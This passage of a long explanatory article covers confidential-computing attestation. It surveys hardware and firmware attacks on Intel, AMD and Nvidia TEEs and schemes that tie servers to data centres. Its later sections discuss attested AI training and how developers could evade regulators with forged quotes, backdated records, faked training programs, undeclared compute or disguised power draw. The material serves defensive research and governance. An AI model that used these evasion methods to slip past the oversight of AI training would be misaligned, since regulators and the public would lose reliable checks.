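Somebody who checked both attestations before pasting medical records into such a chat application could not tell that the operator could read them. The operator could also replace the language model with a cheaper one or alter its answers. The researchers warned users, in a statement quoted by The Hacker News, that false results could come with an attestation that appeared to succeed. Stronger isolation inside the GPU would not have helped, because the GPU that produced the evidence was not protecting the user's data.

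### What Nvidia promises to model owners

Nvidia's documents differ in how they address physical attacks. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats the host operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted. Its list of what the design does not protect against includes flaws in the application and an operator who shuts it down, but not physical attacks. Nvidia's documentation for the same architecture says that confidential computing "considers most physical attacks out of scope" and that the servers should be in physically secure data centres.

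This advice works if the customer can trust the owner of the data centre. Nvidia also wants AI companies to use its technology where the owner may be the attacker. Most AI companies keep their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Another Nvidia reference architecture would let them install these models on machines their customers control, including on the customers' premises. The AI company encrypts the model and releases the key only after attestation succeeds. Nvidia says this protects the model from "the infrastructure, data owner and platform operator".

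A customer with such a machine, like the owner of a PC with PowerDVD, has physical control of a computer that holds somebody else's secret. If the customer used TEE.fail to forge a quote with the expected measurements, the AI company's server could send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The customer could then copy the model, and revoking the server's certificate afterwards would not get the copy back.

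Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to particular processors known to be in secure places. That would shut out forgers elsewhere, but not a customer whose own processor is among those approved.

A business customer is easier to deter than a film pirate, though, because the AI company knows who the customer is, has a contract with them and can sue. That contract is probably a better safeguard than the enclave against a determined customer with an interposer. The enclave is still useful against the customer's curious administrators and outside hackers who break into the server.

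### Attempts to join the evidence in 2026

Intel's Trust Authority documentation describes "composite attestation," in which the service collects independent evidence for the TDX virtual machine and the GPU. Checking both is better than checking one, but the dstack attack showed that two valid pieces of evidence can come from different computers.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia addressed this problem in a draft standard in May 2026. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for a joint verdict on a virtual machine and its GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A service should release its secrets only if the verdict establishes that all the components are trustworthy and bound together. But the field indicating whether they are provably bound is optional, and one of its permitted values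 is "unknown". To get the protection, a service therefore has to require the value "true".

The draft also assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the virtual machine has started, and that GPUs do not share confidential data directly with one another. The second assumption is a problem for large AI models, which developers often split among several GPUs that constantly exchange data.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (July 2026) describes a design that puts the GPU's evidence inside the TDX quote, in the field for data the virtual machine chooses, so that one signature covers both. The design also requires a virtual machine to send all later attestation requests from the same internet address, which makes it harder for an operator to copy the machine's disk and start it somewhere else.

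Nesting the evidence helps as long as the quote is genuine, because the measured software in the virtual machine can collect the report from its own GPU, and an operator cannot swap in another report without invalidating the signature. But an attacker who has extracted the provisioning certification key can put a report from any GPU into the field before signing the quote. The attacker can also send the quote from the expected address if the fake machine is in the same building as the real one.

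Linking the GPU to the virtual machine therefore closes the gap in the dstack evidence without repairing the quote on which the link depends.

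## Tying attestation to a known data centre

A quote identifies the processor and the code, but not where the server is or who can open it. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines so that customers can compare it with the measurements in a quote. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can run the same firmware on a server in a basement. The resulting TDX quote looks exactly like one from Google's cloud.

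A clinic that rents a server directly from Google can mostly ignore this gap, because it has a contract with Google and can sue. It matters more when several companies are involved. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* gives the example of health institutes that pool patient data to train an AI model and have to keep the data in a particular country. One company may run the virtual machine, another the hypervisor, and a third may own the building. The institutes might not have a contract with all of them.

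Attackers can exploit the gap over an ordinary network connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised machine without the user noticing. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

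### Lists of approved processors

The simplest fix, which Chuang and colleagues also suggested, is for a service to keep a list of the servers it trusts, each identified by the unique ID in the certificate used to verify its quotes. A key stolen with TEE.fail is then useful only if it comes from a server on the list.

Secret Network keeps an allowlist of operators. Phala instead lists individual processors, and says anyone can check that programs run only on those processors in verified data centres.

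Users have to trust whoever compiled the list, which in Phala's case is the company selling the service. Moving a server also doesn't change its ID, so if a machine were moved from a guarded building to a garage after Phala added it, its quotes would still match until somebody removed the ID from the list.

### Proof of Cloud

Several of these companies formed an alliance called Proof of Cloud to keep a shared register of processors, so that users would not have to rely on one company's list. iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, an account by one member, names Secret Network, Phala, Automata and Oasis among the others. Human witnesses confirm that a particular hosting company controls a particular processor, and the alliance records the processor's ID.

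Members held the first such ceremony at Devconnect, an Ethereum conference, for five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. zkVerify (2025), which took part, says the witnesses sent the machines random challenges, verified their TDX quotes, and compared hashes of the results. These steps show that a real machine answered, but not which building it was in, so users depend on how carefully the witnesses confirmed its location.

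The witnesses sell TEE services and want the register to look trustworthy, but they also compete with one another, which gives them some reason to check each other's machines properly. A bigger difficulty is that somebody has to check every processor separately, which the engineer says does not scale. In mid-2026 the public could not yet search the register, and the alliance had not deployed the cryptographic check or the continuous monitoring it planned.

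*Mind the Gap*, a workshop paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach with the same title as the Flashbots post, uses "Proof of Cloud" more broadly, to mean any cryptographic proof that a confidential program runs on hardware belonging to a known provider. It compares two ways of producing such a proof.

### Data-centre execution assurance

The first method, data-centre execution assurance (DCEA), relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software a computer starts. Intel vouches for the processor's evidence, and the data centre's operator vouches for the TPM's. The method's name comes from *TEE engineering Part 1*, a 2024 post that criticised Microsoft's attestation service as a "black box". Flashbots later developed the method into a protocol.

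When a customer rents a whole server, the protocol has four steps:

1. As the server starts, the TPM records its early start-up code, its operating system and other software that supports the virtual machines.
2. The TPM creates a signing key and locks it to that record, so the key doesn't work if somebody starts the server with different software. A certificate ties the key to the operator's machine.
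3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public key in its TDX quote.
4. The user sends random numbers and gets back a TDX quote and a statement signed by the TPM. The user checks that both are fresh, that the quote contains the right hash, and that the measurements in the two documents agree.

An attacker might run the virtual machine at home and forward the TPM's part of the exchange to a rented server in Google's cloud. The quote from the home machine would then refer to a different TPM key and wouldn't match the rented server's TPM. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could avoid this mismatch by forging a quote that contains the hash of the rented server's TPM key. To detect the forgery, the user would also need to check the server's ID against a list or notice the delay caused by forwarding, which Flashbots also proposes to measure.

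DCEA requires cloud companies to give customers access to the TPM and to record the start-up process. Flashbots expects some companies to be reluctant, because this adds work and could reveal details of their systems. Flashbots has built a prototype on Google Cloud.

### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, requires less of the operator. Every processor has a permanent ID, and each server generates a server ID when it first starts. The operator records the permanent IDs of the processors it buys. Intel signs a document listing the processors in the server with a given server ID, and the operator signs an endorsement that it owns that server. Quotes include the server ID, so a user can match a quote to an endorsement.

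If the operator sells the server, it should factory-reset it, which generates a new second ID and makes the old endorsement useless. A reset also helps after a key is stolen, because quotes forged under the old ID no longer match a current endorsement.

Any hosting company could sign endorsements, so a small one could offer the same evidence as Google or Microsoft. But someone who steals an endorsed server and skips the reset keeps the endorsement. A dishonest operator could also move an endorsed server somewhere unguarded.

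Such an endorsement could remain valid for years. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by three Intel engineers, includes no way to revoke a single endorsement and relies on expiry dates instead. It recommends short periods, but the default in Intel's tool is five years. The draft's worked example runs from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031, so if somebody stole the endorsed server in December 2026, it could pass as the operator's for another four and a half years. The operator could revoke the certificate it used to sign the endorsement, but that would cancel every other endorsement signed with it.

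Intel has only begun to release the software. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced a first version of the tool that extracts the IDs. That version did not yet produce signed endorsements, which is the next step. The engineer thinks operators will wait until Intel puts endorsements inside the quotes, since they would otherwise have to build a system and soon replace it.

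### What the large clouds vouch for

The three largest cloud companies already offered different evidence of location in mid-2026, when the engineer compared them.

| Cloud | Evidence of location in mid-2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | None for ordinary confidential virtual machines | Outsiders can inspect the firmware's binary but not its source code |
| Microsoft Azure | A certificate chain leading to Microsoft | The hardware measures Microsoft's software layer, not the customer's operating system |
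| AWS Nitro | Amazon's signature on the attestation itself | No hardware memory encryption |

Azure puts its own software layer between the processor and the customer's virtual machine, and that layer reports what the customer's system loads. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but customers can't confirm that the running version matches it. So an Azure customer gets good evidence that the machine is in Microsoft's cloud, but must trust Microsoft about much of what happens there.

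Nitro is simpler, because one signature from Amazon covers both the location and the code. Nitro does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access, so the Signal server group that runs on it depends more on Amazon's honesty than on any chip.

Google has since filled part of its gap. Flashbots reports that Google now offers a "provenance check" for TDX, with a public registry where anyone can look up a server's ID to see whether it belongs to Google. Flashbots has added the check to its own verification software. The check should expose the server in the basement, because its ID would not be in the registry. But the registry is Google's own, and other hosting companies can't use it to vouch for their machines.

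### When the cloud company is the attacker

All of these schemes let users identify the server's owner, which helps only if the owner is honest. AMD and Intel also promise protection against a hostile hypervisor and start-up firmware, so a cloud company should not be able to read a customer's virtual machine using software alone.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, broke this guarantee on an AMD server without touching the hardware. Their attack targets a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. AMD's security processor fills in the table when the protection starts, including the entries that protect the table's own memory. A hypervisor that keeps control of those entries can rewrite the rest.

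The security processor's writes travel over a network inside the chip, which sends each request either to memory or to a device such as a network card. The start-up firmware sets the routes to devices and is supposed to have them locked. The researchers modified the firmware to skip the lock, and the security processor didn't check whether the routes were locked. They added a device route covering the table's addresses. The network checked device routes first, so the security processor's writes never reached memory. Start-up finished normally, and the table stayed as the hypervisor had left it.

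The researchers could now overwrite a protected page that holds each virtual machine's settings, including a bit that turns on debug mode. In debug mode, the security processor decrypts the machine's memory whenever the hypervisor asks. The page was still encrypted, so they could not simply write the value they wanted. But altered ciphertext decrypts to random data, which gave each attempt an even chance of turning debug mode on. The expected number of attempts is

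1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2

Over 1,006 runs, success took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine can't detect the failed attempts. A clinic that checked the attestation report at the start would not learn that the setting changed afterwards.

The same page holds the measurement. The researchers started a harmless virtual machine, saved its measurement and later copied it over that of a malicious one. AMD's security processor then signed a report describing the harmless machine. Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate for the whole attack, but the paper gives that figure only for the forged reports. Each attempt at the debug attack has about an even chance of working, and the attacker can retry until one succeeds.

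None of the lists or endorsements would have exposed the forgery, because a genuine processor in its owner's data centre signed the report. DCEA comes closer to doing so because it can record the host's software, but Flashbots designed it around Intel's technology, and AMD's chips lack some of the registers it uses. Its version for managed clouds also relies on the cloud company to record the machine's start-up correctly.

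The researchers tested one server with a Zen 5 processor in their laboratory. They did not test on a live cloud, because providers restrict firmware changes on rented machines and a mistake could have ruined a machine. An ordinary customer would face the same restriction, so the danger comes from the provider or from someone who has taken over its systems.

### AMD's fix and the attacks that followed

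Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), fixes for its main server processors were ready between 26 November and 15 December, and AMD issued the public notice on 14 April 2026. AMD also published new minimum version numbers for attestation, which customers can use to reject unpatched servers.

AMD rated the severity at 5.9 out of 10, counting serious harm to the integrity of virtual machines but no loss of confidentiality. That is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads all of a machine's memory.

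The timing also shows a problem particular to this technology. The cloud companies have to install the fix before the public hears of the flaw, so, as Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge, possible attackers learn of it before their possible victims.

Researchers continued this line of attack after the repair. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor write values that the attacker had chosen. In November 2026, an ETH Zurich team published Mior, which XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes as another software-only attack on the chip's internal routing. The attack redirects the security processor's writes to a device that the attacker controls, such as a graphics card, which can return the expected values when the processor reads them back.

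The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior gave researchers access to a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on. The researchers say the flaw is separate from Fabricked and from its fix. AMD gives 12 August as the date of its security firmware for Mior, but did not plan to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware until December.

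Intel has not had an equivalent failure, but this is weaker evidence of TDX's security than it sounds. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine TDX too but gave up because Intel's firmware checks are proprietary and undocumented. They cite a review in which Google's Project Zero security team considered malicious firmware on TDX and identified no weaknesses.

Physical attacks inside a guarded building have also become easier. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) presents an interposer that costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install. Earlier devices for current servers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The new one runs at full speed, and after one visit the attacker can do everything else in software.

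The device makes the memory discard selected writes, so the processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. On TDX, the researchers used this to give a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. Intel's optional integrity mode stops them from reading another customer's virtual machine through debug mode, but it doesn't prevent the forgery. The genuine processor again produces the false report, so an endorsement of the server would still match.

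### Whether users are back to trusting the operator

One reader of the engineer's post summed up its advice as "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" (GCE is Google's cloud computing service.) The objection is fair, because each repair requires the clinic to trust the server's owner, and enclaves were meant to make that trust unnecessary.

The engineer replied that the 2025 attacks require physical access, which a guarded data centre denies to outsiders. Flashbots goes further and argues that users of confidential virtual machines always relied on the data centre's owner not to attack the hardware. On this view, the new schemes only identify an owner whom users already had to trust. That is true of physical attacks, which Intel and AMD exclude from the protection they promise. But the argument doesn't apply to Fabricked or Mior, because the two chipmakers do promise protection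 against a hostile hypervisor and firmware.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, defends a more modest purpose for the technology. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the list of trusted parties, and quotes a description of the aim as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Compelled disclosure is when a government orders a company to hand over data. To get at data in a TEE, somebody at the company has to install malicious firmware or attach a device, and the company could lose its customers' trust if a single whistleblower revealed this.

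The engineer is less optimistic about secret legal orders. The US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, and a company that receives one cannot tell the customer. The post argues that a government could force a cloud company to tamper with its systems and a chip maker to hand over its keys, after which the protection would fail. But these letters demand records, so an order to install malicious firmware would presumably need some other legal power. The engineer calls the part about chip makers speculative, but it has some basis for Intel at least, which keeps a copy of each processor's provisioning key. With that copy, a government could in principle forge quotes for a server without physical access to it.

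Glaze better explains what enclaves in a guarded data centre still do, which is to stop curious administrators and make deliberate attacks harder to carry out and to hide. SecurityWeek, reporting on another attack on AMD's virtual machines in January 2026, thought rogue cloud employees could use it but considered real attacks unlikely. However, attacks become easier each time researchers publish working code or a cheaper device. Fear of a whistleblower is also a stronger deterrent for a company with a large cloud business to lose than for a small, little-known hosting firm.

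To avoid trusting an operator at all, users would need a chip that protects its secrets even from someone who can take it apart. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on a chip that never stores its signing key, but regenerates it from tiny variations in the silicon. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The signing component alone is a four-year project, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study.

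## What changes when the attested computation is AI training

The clinic could reasonably trust the company that owned its server, because a large cloud company has little to gain from one customer's records. But in AI training, the machines often belong to the developer whose claims need checking.

### What a training attestation would contain

A training attestation would be a signed statement that a particular program produced a particular set of weights from particular data, using a certain amount of computing. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

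*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines most of this statement precisely. Its software runs in a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia GPU. It hashes the model's architecture, the training data, the training settings, the finished weights and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. It adds these hashes and Nvidia's report on the GPU to the quote, so that one signature covers all of them. A regulator who knows the hash of an approved data set can check that the developer used it, without seeing the data or the weights.

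The data are the awkward part. A training set is often too large for the virtual machine's memory, so it stays on a disk that the operator controls. If the software hashed the whole file before training, the operator could swap records afterwards. The software therefore hashes each record as it reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash instead, which multiplies the hashes of the records and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime number q:

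H = h(r₁) × h(r₂) × … × h(rₙ) (mod q)

Suppose q is 11 and three records hash to 3, 5 and 7. Dividing their product, 105, by 11 leaves a remainder of 6, whatever order the program reads them in. If the operator replaces the third record with one that hashes to 2, the product is 30 and the remainder is 8. The software also hashes each record's position along with its contents, so an operator who supplies record 9 when the program requests record 5 changes the result.

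This definition doesn't cover the amount of computing, which matters if a rule caps the number of operations used to train a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a security processor beside each AI chip issue signed receipts for the work the chip does. Other security processors could add up the receipts and issue a summary, such as "this model took fewer than L operations", without revealing anything else about the run.

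### Who would rely on it, and who might want it to be false

A regulator might use a training attestation to check where a developer's data came from. A customer might want evidence that nobody has put a backdoor in a model. Governments could use attestations to enforce a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot check that their rivals are doing the same.

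The developer may have reasons to want a false attestation. Exceeding a cap on computing could give it a better model than its competitors have. It might want to hide that it trained on forbidden data, or on the questions of a test before publicizing its results. Under a treaty, its own government might help it cheat, so Baker and colleagues look for methods that work even against states determined to hide a violation.

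Crust is the earlier case most similar to attested AI training. Its storage operators could use a forged quote to get paid for files they did not store, just as a developer could use one to get credit for a training run that did not happen as described. The danger in both cases is a false statement, whereas users of Signal and Secret Network risked having their secrets stolen.

### Prototypes and proposals

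Chantasantitam and colleagues tested their software by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, on one Nvidia H100. With the data kept on disk, training took about 401 minutes without the software's measurements and 425 minutes with them, an overhead of 5.6%. When the data fitted in memory, the overhead was 0.014%. Producing the attestation took about a second, so the added time probably isn't what stops developers from attesting to their training.

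Hardware compromise is a bigger problem. The researchers excluded memory-bus interposers and swapped GPUs from the attacks they considered. They used a formal verification tool to show that nobody can forge evidence under their protocol as long as Intel's signing keys stay secret, but WireTap and TEE.fail had extracted such keys a few months earlier. The proof is still useful because it suggests that an attacker would have to break the hardware rather than exploit the protocol.

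The prototype is also far smaller than the training runs governments would want to check. Baker and colleagues consider runs that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest to its share of the data and that a verifier could combine the hashes, but they leave dealing with dishonest machines within a cluster to future work.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a different approach for training methods that protect the privacy of people in the data. According to the paper, training entirely inside a TEE is often impractical, so a processor's TEE keeps the model and sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU. The TEE then repeats a random sample of those calculations to catch false results. This would work with older GPUs that have no confidential mode, but it still relies on the processor's attestation.

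Attesting to the evaluation of a finished model is easier than attesting to its training because evaluation takes much less computing. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three standard tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B inside Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The developer supplies the encrypted model and the auditor supplies the encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave publishes the result with an attestation that contains hashes of the model and the test. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

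Schnabl and colleagues used 500 questions per test and had no GPU in the enclave. In their price table, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (units of text), 48 times the $0.12 for an ordinary GPU. Their headline figure of 21.7 times is for a processor without the enclave. They expect a version with confidential GPUs to be much cheaper. They say everyone involved must trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon.

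They suggest reducing that dependence by running the same test on several vendors' TEEs. A verifier could then require all the results to agree, and a developer would have to break every vendor's hardware to forge them. But each TEE would hold the model and the questions, so breaking any one of them would expose both. Signal avoided this by splitting its secret across vendors. Repeating a test three times is practical, but few developers would agree to train a large model three times.

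Petrie and colleagues propose the most ambitious defense against physical attacks. They would seal the AI chip, its memory and the security processor in an enclosure that wipes the signing key if anyone tries to open it. An attacker would have to get through the enclosure before attaching an interposer to the memory. Anyone could inspect the design, and it would have to withstand attacks by governments.

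Nobody has built this yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to have weaker physical security and to rely on locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras. They expect governments to keep using inspections and whistleblowers to make up for flaws in the hardware.

Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about security features built into AI chips. They expect these features to have "irreparable design flaws" that let developers bypass them, unless somebody makes a major effort to improve the features, which could mean replacing millions of chips. They therefore recommend combining the features with separate monitoring devices, interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise concludes that using TEEs to attest to AI workloads still needs research and development before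 governments can rely on it.

### What makes training easier to protect

A large training run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a building that inspectors can visit, so it is hard to hide. Secret Network gave its master key to strangers whose machines it could not inspect, but a regulator can know in advance which company is training a model and where. The regulator can also list the processors that may sign attestation quotes and reject quotes from any others.

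Endorsements that tie a server to a data centre help less if the data centre belongs to the developer being checked, because they only prove that the developer owns the machine. They help more if the developer rents from a cloud company, because that company would have to take part in any fraud or fail to notice it, and it would risk losing other customers.

Training also needs no secret shared by every machine. On Secret Network, one broken node exposed all the data. If every server in a training run signs for its own share of the work, a stolen key can falsify only that server's share. A run on 10,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, would need 1,250 servers. To falsify the whole run, the developer would have to extract 1,250 keys. At 15 minutes each, the longer of the two published estimates for TEE.fail, this would take one device 13 days:

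1,250 × 15 minutes = 18,750 minutes ≈ 13 days

A rich developer could afford that, but it would need staff to do the work and keep quiet about it. This protection disappears if the design lets one server sign for the whole run, because the developer then needs only one key.

The harm one server could do depends on the claim. One server does 0.08% of the work, so a false receipt from it would hardly affect a claim that the run stayed below a computing cap. But if the developer claims never to have used a certain book, one server could easily make that claim false, because it is enough to secretly add the book to the training.

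The verifier also has less to fear from leaks than Signal's users did, because the weights and data in the enclave already belong to the developer. Secret test questions are an exception. If an auditor sends them to the developer's machine, the developer could extract them, just as a customer could copy a studio's film from their own PC.

### What makes it harder

PowerDVD users had physical access to their PCs, but few had much money to spend on attacking them. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100, so 10,000 of them would cost $300 million. A developer with that budget can buy any interposer that researchers have described, and could also pay for more laborious attacks on the chip itself.

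Inspectors might also come too late. Someone who has extracted a server's key can remove the interposer and leave the server looking normal, so a later inspection would not reveal the extraction. Cameras and seals would therefore have to protect the machines from the time they leave the factory, or at least from the time they receive the keys that the verifier accepts.

Long runs give researchers more time to find a flaw. If they publish serious flaws at random, at an average rate of two a year, the chance of at least one during a 90-day run is

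1 − e^(−2 × 90/365) ≈ 39%

A phone can refuse to connect to a vulnerable Signal server, but a developer halfway through a training run has already spent a great deal of money on it. Stopping 10,000 GPUs for two days to install a fix would waste 20,000 GPU-days, so the developer would have a strong reason to delay it.

Attacks on the memory bus can't be fixed with a patch. Chuang and colleagues say that TEE.fail, one such attack, affects nearly all server TEEs on the market. Nvidia's attestation depends on the host processor, so better GPUs alone would not solve the problem. Baker and colleagues estimate that if the flaw were in the AI chips, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. New host processors would cost less, but they would need a different kind of memory encryption.

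A developer that cheats would also keep quiet about it, whereas film pirates publish what they steal. Intel would therefore not know which stolen keys to revoke.

Governments have a further reason to distrust each other's chips. Intel keeps a copy of each processor's provisioning key, so Chinese inspectors checking an American developer would have to believe that Intel had not shared those copies with the US government. American inspectors would have the same problem with Chinese chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes avoiding this problem with a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. Optical splitters would let both sides check the hashes without trusting the same chip.

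### A flaw on day 60 of a 90-day run

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days. Every night its servers produce quotes covering the day's code, data, and starting and ending weights. Each day starts with the weights from the night before, so the quotes form a chain from the initial random weights to the finished model. On day 60, researchers publish a way to extract the servers' signing keys.

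If the developer has kept the quotes only on its own disks, all of them lose their value as proof, because anyone with the keys can forge a quote on day 61 that looks as if it came from day 30. Even if the developer ran the training honestly, it can no longer prove that with quotes alone.

An outside timestamp prevents this kind of backdating. Each night the developer could send a hash of the day's quotes to the regulator, or publish it in a log that nobody can rewrite, to show that the quotes existed by then. The regulator could also send the servers a fresh random number each morning to include in their quotes, which would show that the quotes were made after the number was sent.

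| Statement | Without outside timestamps | With nightly timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| By day 30 the developer had committed to this record of data and weights | Unproven | Credible |
| The day-30 quotes came from genuine TEEs | Unproven | Credible if the developer did not have the attack by then |
| The quotes from days 61 to 90 came from genuine TEEs | Credible only from repaired servers | Credible only from repaired servers |
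| The finished weights came from the declared code and data | Unproven | Credible only if every day's evidence holds |
| No other machines contributed to the model | Unproven | Unproven |

A timestamp from day 30 rules out a forger who learned of the attack on day 60, but the developer could have known earlier. The chip makers knew of ÆPIC Leak and Fabricked about eight months before the public did, and a developer with its own data centres might get the same early warning as a cloud company, or might find the flaw itself.

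After day 60, timestamps add little because the attack is public by then. If Intel has a fix, the developer can pause training, install it and continue with new keys. Quotes from the repaired servers are credible again, unless the flaw exposed a deeper secret from which an attacker can calculate the new keys, as happened with AMD's Milan processors. The regulator must also use Intel's newest reference values instead of the default ones. If the attack uses the memory bus, the regulator has to rely on seals, cameras and inspections for the last 30 days.

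Repairing the servers does not restore confidence in the first 60 days of training. The new quotes can show that the developer trained honestly from day 61, but that training started from weights whose history is now in doubt.

The regulator could investigate that history by repeating parts of the run on its own machines. A 90-day run lasts 129,600 minutes. Suppose 1% of them are false and the regulator repeats 300, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one false minute is

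1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Checking the minutes the regulator chooses requires repeating only 0.23% of the run. The timestamps are most valuable here, because they prevent the developer from changing its record after it learns which minutes those are. The developer would need to have kept the weights from the start and end of those minutes, and the regulator would have to allow for small numerical differences between machines.

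Random checks are unlikely to catch a single false step. A developer could train one model as declared, then switch to another model's weights and continue training. Only one minute of the record would be false, and the regulator would have a 0.23% chance of choosing it. To catch such switches, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every part of the record, such as checks for sudden jumps in the weights.

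*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that repeats randomly chosen training steps during the run, which avoids storing so many copies of the weights. The software also records a short fingerprint of the model after every step and links the records so that nobody can change one unnoticed. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it needed at most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory of ordinary training.

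This method needs no TEE, but in practice it relies on an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot copy or alter what that program does. Makers of film-playing software used the same kind of protection before SGX, with poor results. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead, which are much slower.

### True evidence about the wrong thing

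A developer can also deceive a regulator without forging anything. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that only copies weights into the model. The developer prepares these weights in advance and hides them in the data. The quote correctly identifies the program, the data and the resulting weights. Rerunning the program gives the same weights, so random checks also pass. The regulator can discover the trick only by examining the code or the data.

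A genuine evaluation result can mislead in a milder way if it comes from a different version of the model than the one people use. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress Llama to fit it into the enclave, and the compressed version answered 51.4% of one test's questions correctly, against 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. They offer an attestation that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but this does not prove that the two behave alike.

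Undeclared machines are the most important case. A developer could declare and perfectly attest a modest training run while training a larger model on undeclared machines elsewhere, and every quote would be true. New processors with better memory encryption would prevent forged quotes but would not reveal the larger run.

Petrie and colleagues would look for undeclared work inside a known data centre by accounting for all of its computing. If 10,000 chips are available for 90 days, the total is 900,000 chip-days. If the receipts record 810,000 chip-days of work and 45,000 of idle time, another 45,000 are unaccounted for. That is enough for 500 chips to do undeclared work for all 90 days.

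Regulators could also monitor a data centre's power use. Chips in a large training run work in step, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used this rhythm to detect training in simulated data from a data centre whose operator claimed to be running only finished models. The method detected at least 96% of runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

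A stolen attestation key does not affect a power meter, but a meter can't replace attestation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran. A developer could declare a task, skip it and use the electricity for something else. An alarm can also have an innocent cause. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a detector that compares a GPU's current with its declared work was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared tasks unrelated to AI. The paper therefore treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly.

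None of these methods can find an undeclared data centre. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem out of their design. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking AI chips from manufacture to destruction, and relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find any that go missing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests checking that every publicly released model matches a verified training run. This could expose a company that sells a model it trained in secret, but a government could train one for its own use without releasing it.
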